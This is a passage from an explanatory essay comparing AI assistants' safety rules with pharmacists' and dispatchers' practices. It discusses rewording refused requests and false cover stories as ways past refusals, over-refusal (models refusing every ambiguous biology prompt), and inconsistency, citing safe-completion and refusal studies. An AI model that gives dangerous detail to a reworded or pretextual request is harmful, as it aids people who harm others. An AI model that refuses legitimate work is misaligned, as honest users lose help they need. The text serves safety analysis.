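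Inconsistency among staff also gives people, including liars, a second chance. Only 23.5% of California pharmacies would supply naloxone without a prescription in 2018, but if their policies were independent, a customer who tried five would have had a 74% chance (1 − 0.765⁵) of finding one that would. Someone wrongly refused by an AI assistant can try another company's, but that may not help if both companies built on the same components or data.

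### Trying again

When a pharmacist turns someone away, that person has to travel to another pharmacy, and for controlled drugs the state database may show the earlier attempts. But a chatbot user who is refused can reword the request in seconds.

Rewording a refused request often gets it answered. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model answered the neutral version in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

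Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, measured how common this is. They wrote 115 sets of requests, each with an innocent, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, and reworded each ambiguous request four times. On average across 20 models, all five wordings of the ambiguous request got safe answers in 53% of sets and unsafe answers in 21%. In 25%, the result depended on the wording. Someone who tried all five wordings would therefore get at least one unsafe answer for about 47% of these requests.

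A low failure rate offers little protection against users who keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success (an invented figure), a user who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse every version of some requests, but a company should still judge a rule by what a user can obtain through repeated attempts.

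Companies could look for repeated attempts, as pharmacists look for repeated early refills. That works only while the user keeps the same account, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter opened another. It could also hurt honest users, such as someone who types three words in a panic, gets a useless reply and then rewords the request with more details.

### Rules that liars can read

OpenAI publishes its rules partly so that the public can tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or a policy. But liars can also learn from a published rule what to claim. Keeping the rule secret would only slow them down, because they can test stories for free or ask the assistant about its policy. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) asked models to state their policies in 45 categories of harm, including whether a professional context would change their answer.

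OpenAI seems to take false stories into account in some rules. Its assistant should not write political persuasion tailored to a particular person, even if users describe themselves and ask it to change their own minds, because otherwise "anyone can circumvent the policy by pretending" to be the target. But OpenAI lets the assistant list shoplifting methods for a user who claims to own a shop, and would address misuse by taking action against the user's account.

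That difference makes sense if a false shopkeeper can do less harm than a political manipulator. A rule can safely be public if a liar gains nothing dangerous by satisfying it, as with free naloxone, or if no story changes the answer. Other rules are vulnerable because anyone who types the right few words can get something harmful. These rules may also work against honest people, since a frightened user is less likely than a prepared liar to know which words count.

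### Is a partial answer like a three-day supply?

Pharmacists limit the harm of a false claim by dispensing only a small quantity, such as a three-day supply. A user can keep an AI assistant's answer indefinitely and pass it on. The assistant can still limit harm by leaving out details, which is the idea behind OpenAI's "safe completions".

OpenAI previously trained its models to judge whether a request was acceptable, then either answer fully or refuse. Yuan and colleagues instead trained models to judge whether the answer would be safe. In the first stage, a model read the safety policy and responded in one of three ways: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal that offered alternatives. OpenAI then trained the model on the good examples with the policy removed, so that it learned to apply the policy without seeing it.

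In the second stage, the model practices answering, and two other models score each reply from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (*h*) and one for safety (*s*). The reward is *h* × *s*. Helpfulness includes good alternatives and clear explanations as well as direct answers. These invented scores for one risky request show how the formula works.

| Reply | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
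| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General advice with too much detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General advice with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The formula doesn't depend on whether the user's story is true, so it suits unverifiable requests better than a method that tries to guess intent. An assistant should still refuse a user who announces a plan to hurt someone, but an innocent story should not make dangerous detail acceptable.

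Yuan and colleagues tested it on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects. GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained this way, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful overall. On a separate set of prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of them could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

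GPT-5 Thinking was a stronger model in other ways, so some of that improvement may not come from safe completions. The fairer test compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. Safe-completion training therefore seems to make answers more helpful without making them less safe, but the evidence that it makes them much safer is weaker. OpenAI ran all these tests itself.

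Later research casts doubt on general answers in particular. Uppaal and colleagues sorted replies to ambiguous requests by type and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge their safety.

| Type of reply | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| General answer to the original request | 58% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 52% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 19% |

The table shows that general answers are often unsafe, since an overview with no instructions can still reveal where a system is weak. It doesn't prove that leaving out steps makes an answer worse, because models may give general answers mostly when a request is especially risky. When asked separately about requests it had answered unsafely, GPT-5.4 often identified them as ones where it should limit or refuse its answer.

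A partial answer may not be a deliberate precaution. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts, including a group of models that often answered ambiguous ones in part. Only 32.4% of that group's 540 partial answers showed signs of concern about safety. In the same test, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus directly refused every ambiguous prompt. As a compromise, *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes keeping the refusal but adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

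A partial answer from an AI assistant is a poor equivalent of a pharmacist's limited supply. Three days of tablets fully protect a genuine patient for three days, and the patient then has to see a prescriber, who can check the story. A partial answer may help nobody, and the user can immediately ask for the rest. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that some users start with a general discussion and then nudge the model toward specifics.

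The closer counterpart is the poison specialist who won't name a lethal dose but explains how to store the bottle. This works when honest and dishonest users need different things. The families in the earlier example mostly need help with a search, which is of little use to a stalker. When everyone needs the same detail, withholding it hurts honest users as much as it hinders dishonest ones. A caller reporting a cardiac arrest needs exact instructions, and there is no reason to withhold any of them.

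### Consistency

Human staff get tired and irritated, and they differ from one another, as the NHS 111 clinicians did. ChatCPR followed its script more completely than human dispatchers did, and a clinical protocol improved most models' replies to suicidal disclosures. These results suggest that scripts transfer well to AI assistants, at least for telling them what to do next.

An assistant doesn't get tired, but it can still be inconsistent. Uppaal and colleagues scored each reply's usefulness from 0 to 1, counting unsafe replies as 0. When the same request was reworded, the best and worst replies differed by 0.29 on average, and by 0.15 when only safe replies were compared. A tired nurse might forget to ask about suicide, but she is unlikely to skip the question because a patient's blood tests were normal. ChatGPT Health in effect did this when its crisis banner failed to appear for a patient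 with normal results.

A company can test whether its assistant follows a rule consistently more easily than a call center can test its staff. It can put the same emergency to the assistant in 1,000 wordings overnight, before any user depends on the answer, while a call center supervisor usually has to learn from past calls. If the answers vary, the written rule was not enough to make the assistant consistent.

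### Responsibility gaps

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. If the machine changes its own rules as it learns, he argued, nobody has enough control to deserve blame. He concluded that society must either accept the gap or stop using such machines, and he thought stopping was unrealistic.

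One reply is that people who let a machine act for them accept responsibility in advance, so there is no responsibility gap. The philosopher Peter Königs argues that such gaps need not worry us much even if they exist. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reject both complacency and simple technical or legal fixes. They divide the problem into four gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision to the person it harmed, nobody who can account for it to the public, and nobody who feels a duty to prevent the harm.

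Answering millions of people narrows the first of these gaps. OpenAI can't predict one reply to one user, but it can measure how often its assistant gives a certain kind of reply and estimate the consequences. In the dementia example, a company that chose to give out tracking instructions could not plausibly call the resulting stalking unforeseeable. It would know more about the likely harm than a dispatcher knows about any single call.

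Explaining an assistant's mistakes is a harder problem. A dispatcher can tell a bereaved family what she heard and why she sent nobody, and they can judge whether to believe her. A company can show the family the conversation and the rule, but it may be unable to explain why the assistant broke the rule when slightly different wording might have produced a safe answer.
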